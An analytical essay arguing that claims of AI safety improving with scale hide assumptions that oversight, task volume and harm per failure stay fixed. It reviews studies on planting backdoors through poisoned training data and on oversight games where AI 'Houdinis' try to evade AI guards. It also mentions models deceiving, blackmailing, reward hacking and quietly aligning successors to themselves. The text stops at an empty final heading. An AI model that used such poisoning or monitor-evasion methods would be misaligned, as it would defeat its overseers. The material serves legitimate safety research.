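# Hidden proportionality assumptions in arguments that AI safety improves with scale

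## Arguments that more capable AI is safer AI

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what its developers and users intend. For most of the 2010s, many people in the field thought developers might have to solve alignment on the first attempt or risk human extinction. A more hopeful view has since gained ground. Its supporters think more capable systems generally behave better, or at least that the good behaviour of today's systems will persist in more capable ones.

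Transformer's news article *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) gives two examples of this change of mood. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress.

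### Basic terms

Capability is the difficulty and variety of the tasks a system can complete. A cook who can cater a wedding is more capable than one who can only fry an egg. "Scale" means growth in capability, whether from model size, training or tools. A safety property is a measurable feature of a system's behaviour that people want to keep, such as a low rate of misbehaviour per task. In a restaurant kitchen, it might be the share of meals that make nobody ill. The overseer is the person, AI model or combination of the two that judges whether the work is acceptable, like a head chef who tastes each dish before it goes out.

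A proxy is the score developers use to train or test a system, as distinct from the outcome people want. If a restaurant owner wants good food but pays bonuses for five-star reviews, the reviews are a proxy. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that fails or damages the intended goal. A cook who gives free desserts to anyone who posts five stars is reward hacking. The free desserts are a shortcut, which is a way of getting a good score without doing the intended task.

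A carryover argument is an inference that a safety property seen at one capability level will also hold at a higher one. Someone reasons this way if they book a cook for a wedding of two hundred because the cook has made them fifty good omelettes. The wedding may well go fine, but that depends on more than the cook's ability to make a good omelette.

### The trend argument

In its strongest form the argument runs:

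1. Over several generations, each new AI model has misbehaved less often on tests than the one before.
2. Capability rose a great deal over those generations, and developers changed their training methods repeatedly, without reversing the decline.
3. Progress from one model to the next is gradual, so the next model will closely resemble the present one.
4. Therefore the next model will misbehave less often still.

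In a 2023 forum dispute, a commenter argued that nearly all the empirical evidence suggested that "more capable systems are generally easier to work with in almost every way". The commenter said that techniques from weaker models carried straight over to stronger ones and usually worked better on them. This was a reply to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who expected large enough advances in capability to break the alignment properties people want under every known technique. Mowshowitz had said so in the discussion below his *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). That post disputed a prize-winning essay by the AI researcher Quintin Pope about the "sharp left turn", a feared event in which AI systems suddenly become much more general and their existing alignment breaks. Pope had argued that human evolution, the usual analogy, provides no evidence for such an event.

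The comment included no measurements. An immediate objection was that the claim would become false if a system were scheming, meaning that it behaved well only to avoid being corrected. A more technical objection in the same thread concerned applying a fixed length of training to stronger models.

Pope's own version was narrower and better supported. He paired eight alignment techniques with eleven recent capability advances and expected catastrophic interference in none of the 88 pairings. He wrote that interference so far "seems small and manageable", although developers had made almost no effort to avoid it, and he described his argument as this trend "being projected forwards". He limited the argument to a scenario in which AI systems take over capability research and do it much as people do, only faster, and he denied making a general case that alignment is easy.

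Mowshowitz conceded that the techniques' record was "not zero evidence", since they could have failed already and had not. But the successes all came from systems of roughly similar capability, and his reasons for expecting failure concerned much more capable systems.

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso extends the trend from techniques to motives. He asks why models would "suddenly start having thoughts of taking over, if they never have yet", and describes himself as fairly but not fully convinced that models are coming to share their developers' intentions. His question is fair, but it understates the evidence of misbehaviour so far. Transformer notes that researchers who set out to elicit misaligned behaviour have obtained blackmail, deception and cheating. The first premise can still hold, because it concerns how often models misbehave, and that rate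 can fall while serious cases remain.

A falling failure rate is evidence against the view that alignment would fail early and often. It is much weaker evidence against the view of Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is a founding text of the pessimistic side. Bostrom predicted that AI systems would become easier to direct as they improved, until they were strong enough to gain by turning on their operators, so he and the optimists expect the same trend over the range measured so far. The essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* makes a related point. It describes the optimists' case as empirical, with a fairly convincing theory behind it, and the older pessimistic case as "almost purely theoretical", but argues that the two camps are discussing different things, because the pessimists' subject was always "scarily powerful artificial agents" and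 not the models that the optimists have data on.

### The competence argument

This argument supplies a reason for the trend, and so does not depend on extrapolating a curve.

1. Many harmful failures are mistakes: the system misreads a request, forgets an instruction or overlooks an obvious consequence.
2. More capable models infer people's intentions better and make fewer careless errors.
3. Developers can train models to act on what they understand, and already do so with fair success.
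4. Therefore more capable models will cause fewer harmful failures.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to free some space on a laptop. A weak model might delete the family photographs because they are the largest files. A stronger model infers that nobody would want that and deletes old installers instead.

The second premise looked doubtful not long ago. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known scientists in AI, were still debating whether a machine could ever understand human values. Leading systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated environments. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which had little to do with what people care about. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, begin with pretraining on vast amounts of human writing. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer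 that the resulting model "understands human values fairly innately". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likewise writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining. Anthropic builds on this when it trains its model Claude to follow a written constitution, because a rule against harmful conduct can guide only a model that already has some grasp of what "harmful" means.

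After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, people used the argument to challenge pessimists about alignment. Matthew Barnett described a dispute over whether researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long warned that alignment would be very hard, should change their minds because GPT-4 seemed to understand human values fairly well.

Critics reply that a model can understand a person's wishes without serving them, as a con artist does. The third premise is meant to answer this objection, and its defenders can point out that current models usually follow the instructions they understand. It is harder to say whether they would still do so without close supervision. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, compares the claim that alignment generalises farther than capabilities, which it traces to Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge, with the opposite claim.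 Its conclusions are mostly pessimistic, but it reconciles the two claims partly by noting that the two sides assume different amounts of autonomy and supervision. If they do, the disagreement is partly about the conditions under which the models will work, and not only about the models themselves.

### The succession argument

1. Developers already have a model they can trust, and it can help them to train and check a model that is only slightly stronger.
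2. If the stronger model proves trustworthy too, it can do the same for the next, and so trust passes up the chain to systems far more able than any person.

Joshua Clymer has worked out a detailed version, but the idea got its sharpest public test when Garriga-Alonso defended it, along with the trend argument, in a long comment on an essay by Evan Hubinger.

### Garriga-Alonso against Hubinger

Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods. In the essay, he explained why he considers alignment a hard, unsolved problem, but he began by calling most current language models pretty well aligned. He worried that the field had not yet encountered the parts that would make the problem hard. People can still read what a model did and judge it, and the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to recognise. His colleague Jan Leike similarly told Transformer that researchers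 are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet truly superhuman.

Garriga-Alonso thought this was too pessimistic. He wrote that alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Developers can learn from a model that misbehaves, as engineers learn from a bridge that falls. He argued that no single new model would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because frontier models need a great deal of capital, they improve slowly during training, and progress between them has been smooth. He then compared the succession of models to mathematical induction. He reasoned that a new model is less capable than its trusted predecessor for most of its training, so developers can instil good values early and then need only preserve them.

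In his reply, Hubinger agreed that present levels of effort were working and called current models quite well aligned. He also accepted that the main hope for the future was for each model to help align its successor, and he gave this a reasonable chance of success. But he expected the problem to become substantially harder. He argued that a misaligned model would not need to be strong enough to seize power if people were using it to design its successor, because it could quietly align the successor to itself. He reported that Anthropic still relies extensively on direct human review, which Garriga-Alonso accepted as a fair point and a reason for less confidence. Hubinger also doubted that the gap between one model and the next would stay small. He wrote that capability grows smoothly but exponentially, so the gap keeps increasing.

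Another participant asked what units the gap between successive models should be measured in. One common measure, from the organisation METR, is the length of task a model can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. If that length *h* doubles every *T* months, then over *d* months it grows by *h* × (2^(*d*/*T*) − 1) hours, which gets larger as *h* does. Measured in doublings, the growth over the same period is always *d*/*T*. For example, if four successive models can complete tasks of one, two, four and eight hours, the gaps between them are one, two and four hours, but each gap is one doubling. The participant preferred to count in doublings, and added that scores based on benchmarks or on head-to-head comparisons between models have risen roughly linearly over time.

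Hubinger acknowledged that the measurement was tricky but still found METR's figures compelling. He also pointed to AI revenue, which has grown exponentially and may track how much human work the systems can do. But succession requires the trusted model to distinguish good work from bad in a stronger model's output, and neither hours nor doublings measure that ability.

In a profile for a research training programme, Garriga-Alonso calls the alignment of current models "basically solved" and lists future models among the remaining risks. His opponent in a later debate, *Will we get alignment by default?*, also doubted that future models would be safe, arguing that developers may get only one attempt and that current methods are too weak to scale. By the end of the debate, the two men differed little about current models.

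### What the premises leave out

All three arguments are carryover arguments, and their premises are almost entirely about the system rather than its overseer. A test records only the misbehaviour that somebody noticed, so the recorded rate can fall because models behave better or because their checkers miss more. The trend argument gives no way to tell which has happened. The word "slightly" in the succession argument does refer to the gap between the checking model and the model it checks, but no premise explains why that gap would stay small.

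The premises also don't specify how hard the tasks are or what actions the system can take. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes than a weaker one on the same task, but people tend to give stronger models harder tasks. An assistant that can only suggest a payment might err as often as one that can send it, but with very different results. A model that understands a request better may also see more ways to satisfy the proxy without doing the job, and no premise limits how many of these shortcuts do harm. Each conclusion follows only if overseers, tasks, actions and shortcuts stay the same or change in step with capability.

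## What a hidden proportionality assumption is

A proportionality assumption is an unstated premise that some quantity other than the system's capability stays constant, or grows at the same rate as capability, so that it can be left out of the argument. The phrase is descriptive and is not an established term in AI safety.

It is easy to assume such a premise without noticing. The customer who books the omelette cook for a wedding is also relying on the size of the kitchen, the number of helpers and the time it takes to carry plates to the tables. Nobody had thought about these because they made no difference when the cook was frying one omelette at a time.

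Every prediction holds something fixed, but this is a mistake when the fixed quantity is likely to change because capability has changed. Developers give stronger models harder work and wider permissions because the models are stronger, so task difficulty and permissions are poor choices to hold fixed.

### Three forms

The simplest hidden proportionality assumption is that a quantity stays constant. For example, a developer finds that a new model misbehaves on one task in a thousand and concludes that it will cause little trouble, without asking whether people will give it a hundred times as many tasks as before. The developer could test the assumption by counting the tasks.

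In other cases people assume that a quantity grows in step with capability. They accept that systems will become far stronger but expect overseers to keep pace, so that the capability gap (the difference in ability between a system and its overseer on the work under review) stays constant. Supporting this assumption requires comparing how fast systems and overseers improve, because overseers can improve every year and still fall behind.

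*The Sweet Lesson*, an essay on research strategy, makes this second form an explicit design goal. It argues for safety methods that improve as computing power grows. Its examples include a guardrail, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, whose risk estimates become more reliable the longer it computes. Stating the premise openly lets others test it, but a method that improves with computing power can still improve too slowly.

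People can also treat a quantity as irrelevant, meaning that the result stays the same however much the quantity changes. For example, someone who believes that a model with good values will behave well whatever tools it has is treating the action space, the set of actions open to the system, as irrelevant. A test of this belief would have to give the same model more tools and see whether its behaviour got worse. Showing only that the number of tools has grown would not refute the belief, because it already allows for that.

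### Failure without a jump

A proportionality assumption can fail without distribution shift or a sudden threshold, two better-known problems that look similar. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a system receives in use differ from those in its training or tests. A sudden threshold is a level of capability at which behaviour changes abruptly, as in the "sharp left turn" that Pope and Mowshowitz argued about.

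Suppose a shop uses an AI system to decide on refunds, and two employees check its decisions. The mix of requests, the system's behavior and its error rate all stay the same. As the shop grows, the number of decisions doubles every year, while better software lets the employees check 50% more each year. If they could check every decision at the start, they can check 75% after one year, 56% after two and 24% after five. By then most of the wrong refunds go out unseen, even though both the number of decisions and the number the employees can check grew steadily, without a sudden jump.

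The trend argument relies on gradual progress. Smooth progress is a good reason to expect no sudden jump, but not a reason to expect two smooth curves to have the same slope.

The two problems can still occur together. When people give a stronger model harder tasks, the inputs change and the overseers' job usually gets harder too. Testing the model on harder tasks would address the change in inputs but wouldn't make oversight any easier.

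### A formula for uncaught harm

A simple formula keeps the quantities apart. It is an illustration, not an empirical law:

*H* = *n* × *q* × *m* × *L*

- *H* is the expected uncaught harm over some period.
- *n* is the number of consequential actions the system takes.
- *q* is the rate of misbehaviour per action.
- *m* is the share of misbehaviour that overseers miss.
- *L* is the average loss from each missed case.

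With these definitions the formula is only bookkeeping, and people who disagree about AI risk can all accept it. They disagree about how the four terms change as systems improve. Suppose that as capability *C* grows, the misbehaviour rate *q* falls as *C*^(−*a*), while *n*, *m* and *L* rise as *C*^*b*, *C*^*c* and *C*^*d*. Multiplying the terms gives

*H* ∝ *C*^(*b* + *c* + *d* − *a*)

so harm falls only if *a* is greater than *b* + *c* + *d*. Someone who argues directly from a falling misbehaviour rate to falling harm has in effect set *b*, *c* and *d* to zero, or at least assumed that their sum is smaller than *a*.

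Here is an example with numbers, in which the loss per case stays the same.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions | 1 million | 10 million |
| Misbehaviour rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Cases of misbehaviour | 100 | 500 |
| Share missed by overseers | 10% | 20% |
| Uncaught cases | 10 | 100 |

The stronger system misbehaves half as often per action but leaves ten times as many uncaught cases. To keep uncaught cases at ten, its misbehaviour rate would have to be 1 in 200,000, a twentyfold improvement instead of a twofold one. If the stronger system also did twice as much damage in each uncaught case, the total harm would be twenty times that of the weaker system.

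Suppose the stronger system is ten times as capable on some scale. The number of actions also rose tenfold, so the exponent *b* is 1. A factor of two corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3, so *a* and *c* are each about 0.3. The improvement in behaviour contributes about 0.3, compared with a combined 1.3 from the extra actions and the weaker checking.

This comparison doesn't depend on how capability is measured. The choice between hours and doublings mattered in the debate between Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso, but here a different scale multiplies all four exponents by the same factor, which doesn't affect the inequality. Measuring capability in doublings turns the power laws into exponentials, but the sign of *b* + *c* + *d* − *a* still determines whether harm rises or falls.

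The algebra is also consistent with safety improving with scale. If the stronger system misbehaved only once in a million actions and overseers still missed 10% of cases, its ten million actions would leave one uncaught case. The exponents *c* and *d* could also be negative, since better AI checkers might reduce the share of cases that overseers miss, and better backups might reduce the loss from each mistake. An optimist who makes these claims is no longer relying on a hidden assumption but still needs evidence.

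The power laws are a simplification because *m*, the share missed, cannot exceed 100% and so cannot follow a growing power law indefinitely. An average loss can also mislead when a few rare cases cause most of the damage, since a long record of small losses provides little evidence about rare large ones.

The terms can also affect each other. If developers train a model against their own checks, they may remove the misbehaviour that the checks detect and leave the rest. The measured rate of misbehaviour then falls, but overseers miss a larger share of what remains. Whether this happens depends on evaluation coverage, which is the share of the ways work can be good or bad that the checks register.

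EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* describes a similar problem in oversight. More advanced AI will be better at both evading monitors and building them, but whether the AI actually helps build them depends on the path taken so far. People get honest help with the next monitor if they catch uncooperative behaviour early, but may lose that help if they miss it. On this account, early success or failure in oversight changes the later value of *c*. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat the chance of successful oversight as a function of both sides' capabilities, which is at least the right kind of function for *m*.

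### Garrabrant's robustness to scale

The closest earlier statement of the idea is Scott Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Garrabrant asked whether a proposal for safe AI would still work if the AI's capability changed, and he distinguished three kinds of robustness.

A proposal is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant suggested asking what would happen if the AI fully maximised whatever it was optimising for. Suppose developers reward an AI for one thing and add restrictions so that the best way to achieve it also has a side effect they like. A stronger AI may find a way around the restrictions, and the side effect would then disappear.

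Conversely, a proposal is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the AI being strong enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts only on those predictions. If it builds many poor predictions on top of one another, the errors can multiply until it pursues what looks like a random goal. He thought designers could not expect such a system to keep working at low capability, but might at least make it fail gracefully.

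Robustness to relative scale is the closest of the three to a proportionality assumption. A proposal is robust in this way if it does not depend on the parts of an AI system being about equally powerful. *Robustness to Scale* gives the example of a system in which one part suggests plans and another, the verifier, looks for problems in them. If the part that suggests plans grows stronger relative to the verifier, it may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

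This can happen even if the verifier never gets worse. Suppose there are a thousand bad plans, and the verifier would wrongly approve ten of them. If a weak suggester proposes bad plans at random, the verifier will approve 1% of them. A strong suggester that searches for plans likely to be approved will tend to find those ten, so almost every bad plan it proposes may pass. In the formula, *m* would then rise from 1% to nearly 100%, even though the verifier and the list of bad plans are the same.

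Garrabrant's notion is narrower than a proportionality assumption because it covers only the relative strength of subsystems. The overseer may be a person, and the number of actions and the loss from each mistake are not subsystems either. One commenter on the post proposed a generalisation that comes closer. They expected that many properties of a system and its environment could change without breaking alignment, and thought the hard part was working out which properties deserve attention.

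In the discussion below *Robustness to Scale*, another commenter doubted the value of relative scale, arguing that developers can often get strong evidence about relative capabilities, backed by good theoretical reasons. Their own alignment scheme assumed only that a model is not much better after one more training update than before. A reply pointed out that the two sides of an oversight problem often do different jobs. Training might improve a model at suggesting plans faster than at checking them, so a small step in overall training would not guarantee a small gap between the two abilities. The commenter agreed that these asymmetric cases are the interesting ones and that such a weak assumption is rarely enough.

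The succession argument has the same problem. A new model may be only slightly stronger overall but much stronger at the particular thing its predecessor has to check.

Garrabrant said that he wrote the post to communicate a concept, not to persuade. He was worried partly because he felt that AI is still early on an S-shaped curve of capability, so large differences could appear quickly, but he offered no data for this. He also accepted that people might have to depend on systems that are not very robust, but thought they should then be aware of this and careful not to push those systems too far. A third commenter, drawing on the study of complex systems, was less comfortable even with designs that look robust, because properties that seem independent of scale usually hold only across some orders of magnitude.

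### Poisoned training data

In research on data poisoning, a proportionality assumption failed an experimental test. Poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developers do not want. The attacker often aims to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. Developers take much of their pretraining data from the public web, where anyone can publish.

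Researchers had usually described such an attack by the percentage of the data that the attacker controls. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data in their main experiments and found that a backdoor producing gibberish still worked at 0.001%. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, larger models look safer, because they train on more data and the attacker has to plant more poisoned documents. With documents of about 1,700 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), poisoning 0.1% of a typical training set would take about 7,000 documents for a model with 600 million parameters and about 155,000 for a model with 13 billion.

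Early evidence that the percentage might be the wrong measure was mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) kept the number of poisoned examples at 100 and varied the size of the model. A model with 3 billion parameters made the attacker's intended mistakes more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which attackers tried to reduce performance in general, and an 11-billion-parameter model was less susceptible than the smaller ones.

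The 2024 pretraining experiments could not show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents matters, because Zhang's team trained models of every size on the same amount of data. When the total is fixed, the percentage determines the number. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data.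 They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, training 72 models in all.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack counted as a success if it raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50. It failed at every model size with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed 0.0035% of the tokens at every size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

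In these results, the requirement lay between 100 and 250 documents at each model size, so it was not necessarily constant and could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 from the smallest model to the largest. Growth in proportion to the data would have meant a factor of about 22, which the experiment rules out over this range.

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, although the examples were less effective when many fell in the same training batch.

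In fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to particular tasks, the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples with little effect on the attack. Their fitted curves imply that the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a hundredfold increase in data requires only three to five more. The team cautioned that other formulas could behave similarly over the same range.

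The study has considerable limits. It tested simple backdoors in models far smaller than today's leading ones, and it did not show that they would persist through realistic post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In one of the team's tests, simulated post-training almost eliminated the German backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Anthropic said in its summary that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argued that the difficulty of getting any material into a training set already limited attackers more than the number of documents they needed did.

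Souly and colleagues concluded that attacks become easier as models grow, because the amount of material an attacker must plant stays nearly constant while the opportunities to plant it expand "proportionally" with the training data. But they measured only the amount required, not the opportunities. Those may not grow in proportion if developers filter larger datasets more carefully or choose better sources. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the old reason for thinking larger models safer, but weaker evidence that larger models are in greater danger.

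Later studies of model size have found mixed results. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a more harmful backdoor survived clean post-training and, at a fixed poisoning rate, succeeded more often in larger models, although its success fell sharply at lower rates. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied planted material that favoured one entity over another. At a fixed rate, this material affected pretrained models of different sizes roughly equally. After instruction tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

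For some kinds of harm the percentage does matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines the general loss of quality on clean text rather than backdoors. In the paper's training runs, this damage followed a power law in ε, the poisoned share of the data. In a simplified mathematical model, the exponent depends on whether the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of training samples. If it does, the damage scales as ε^(*q*/(*q*+2)), where *q* now describes how rare extreme examples are in the data. If samples become plentiful relative to dimensions, the damage scales as ε^(2−2/*q*). With *q* = 2, reducing the poisoned share tenfold reduces the damage about threefold in the first case and tenfold in the second.

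*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that the amount of clean data can affect whether poisoning succeeds. Assuming that it is irrelevant, because the number of poisoned documents was found to decide success, can therefore also be a mistake. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training did not explain the change, since training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

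They propose that the clean data provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always appear together, so training tends to link the hidden trait to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the trait, so the name becomes the better predictor of the trait. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect, which still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

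Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with examples of reward hacking, each paired with a prompt that asked for it. When all the training examples were of this kind, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When only 20% of the examples in a training set of the same size were of this kind, it did so 15.7% of the time. A developer who tested the suspicious examples on their own could therefore judge them nearly harmless, then create the backdoor by mixing them with good data.

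## The premise that overseers keep pace with the systems they check

The share of misbehaviour that overseers miss, *m* in the formula for uncaught harm, depends partly on how capable they are compared with the system they check. People who expect *m* to stay the same as systems improve usually assume that overseers don't fall further behind at the work being judged. This premise allows overseers to be weaker than the system at that work, and it allows the gap in general ability to widen.

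*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on the use of AI to do AI research, defines an "oversight gap" as the oversight needed minus the oversight achieved. It treats an organisation's capacity for oversight, such as its expertise, staff and monitoring tools, as a separate quantity, because a company can have the capacity and still skip checks to save money. The premise that overseers keep pace concerns their capacity, so it could be true while the oversight gap grows.

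### Leike's picture

Leike (2023) described a graph of task difficulty and AI progress in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk dated 26 February. As AI improves, the difficulty of the tasks it can do rises, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expected reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer, to start failing around the point where the two lines cross. Beyond that point, raters can no longer tell a good answer from one that only looks good, so training may reward either.

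The graph was a sketch without units or data, and it showed people working unaided. As a remedy, Leike proposed scalable oversight, meaning methods that let weaker overseers reliably judge stronger systems. He imagined a series of task levels. People can evaluate level-one tasks by themselves. For level-two tasks, they need an AI assistant trained only on level-one tasks. For example, one model writes a large program, another points out possible bugs, and a person checks each one. For level-three tasks, people need an assistant trained on level-two tasks, and so on. Each level raises the line for what people can evaluate, but nothing in the scheme guarantees that it rises as fast as the line for what AI can do.

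Leike himself raised a difficulty with this. People may not know which level a task belongs to, and the system may identify the level more accurately than they do. It could then behave well only on tasks it identifies as checkable.

Leike also suggested a way to test whether AI assistance helps evaluators. Researchers take a real answer, introduce a subtle flaw, and show evaluators either the original or the flawed version at random. Only some evaluators get AI help. In an earlier experiment with summaries, people found more flaws when they had model-written critiques, although Leike described the effect as fairly subtle. An audience member pointed out that evaluators might learn to recognise signs of tampering instead of real flaws, and Leike agreed that this was a good point.

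He has since become more hopeful, writing in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He also notes there that OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in evaluations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on test cases. But people caught those faults, so they come from the part of the graph where evaluation still works.

### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues replaced the sketch with measurements. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They had language models play both roles against one another and rated each model separately in each role.

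The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

A Guard rated equal to its opponent wins half of its games. One rated 200 points lower wins 24%, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

For general ability, the team used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then asked how much a model's rating as a Guard or Houdini rises when its general score *g* rises. They proposed a line with a flat stretch at each end:

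- *E*(*g*) = *E*₁ if *g* ≤ *g*₁
- *E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) if *g*₁ < *g* < *g*₂
- *E*(*g*) = *E*₂ if *g* ≥ *g*₂

Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, each extra point of general ability adds *α* points of skill at the game. Below *g*₁ the player is too weak for extra ability to help, like a toddler at chess, and above *g*₂ the player has already mastered the game, as competent adults have mastered noughts and crosses.

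The team first tried this on a version of Nim in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11 and 16. Language models wrote programs that played against each other. Their ratings roughly followed the predicted shape, levelling off once models had found the winning strategy. Some weaker models departed from the curve, and the team thought this might be because Chatbot Arena measures what people like as well as ability.

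The premise holds on the sloping stretch only if the Guard's line is at least as steep as the Houdini's. The gap also stops widening if both sides reach their upper plateaus, but it widens fastest if the Guard reaches its plateau first and the Houdini keeps improving.

### Results from the four games

The team then measured these lines in four games closer to real oversight. The success rates below are estimates for a Guard that starts 400 general points behind the Houdini it eventually has to check. They assume the optimal number of intermediate overseers, whose role is explained later.

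| Game | The Guard's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guard | 9.4% |

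The 51.7% for Debate can't be compared directly with the much lower figures for the other games, because a judge who tossed a coin would get 50% in Debate, while a random player almost never wins the others.

In Wargames, extra ability helped Guards and made little difference to Houdinis, yet the best success rate with any number of steps was only 9.4%. A single direct contest therefore can't do better, which by the Elo formula means the Guard starts at least 390 points behind in skill at the game itself. Gaining more skill from extra ability helps an overseer only if the gain is large enough to make up for a poor start.

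Backdoor Code is the only game in which Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did. A Houdini had to alter a program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong output for one secret input. Stronger models succeeded more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard. The Houdinis' larger gain therefore reflects programming ability more than skill at deception.

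These games resemble real oversight only loosely. The Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers instructed them to. The backdoors were in short, self-contained programs and were often obvious to people, whereas a real attack might be spread over many files. In Wargames, a third model narrated the scenario and decided whether the AI had escaped. The Debate results came from sets of only 20 questions, and on one of the four sets neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

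The estimates at 400 points also go beyond the models tested. The 14 models' Chatbot Arena scores ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 (a version of GPT-4o), a span of 274 points. To reach 400, the team had to extend the fitted lines and assume that neither side plateaued. The study is good evidence that overseers and the systems they check can improve at different rates, and that the rates depend on the task. It is much weaker evidence about how often oversight would succeed in practice.

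### Several overseers in a row

Engels and colleagues also worked out the arithmetic of the succession argument, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. They called this nested scalable oversight. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

*P*(*n*) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

More steps make each contest easier but add another chance to fail. When general ability helps both sides equally, one point for one point, the product simplifies to

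*P*(*n*) = (1 + 10^((*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400))^(−*n*)

where *G* is the total gap in general ability and *D* is the gap in skill at the game between the first Guard and the final Houdini. Take *G* = 500 and *D* = 300, so that a Guard would be 200 points ahead of a Houdini of equal general ability. One direct step succeeds 15% of the time. Two steps of 250 points succeed 18% of the time, and three steps 16%. Adding an intermediate overseer helps a little, but adding two is worse than adding one.

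In games where Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do, the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, but a single step was best again for larger gaps. If the Houdini has the advantage even at equal general ability, extra steps don't help, because the Guard will probably lose each one.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which would be false if a misaligned model helped its successor in the way Hubinger feared.

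Even a constant gap between overseers and the systems they check gives no lasting protection if oversight must succeed repeatedly. If each round carries a chance *p* of permanent failure, the chance of having stayed in control falls to one half after log(1/2)/log(1 − *p*) rounds, or about 69 rounds when *p* is 1%.

### An example with unequal slopes

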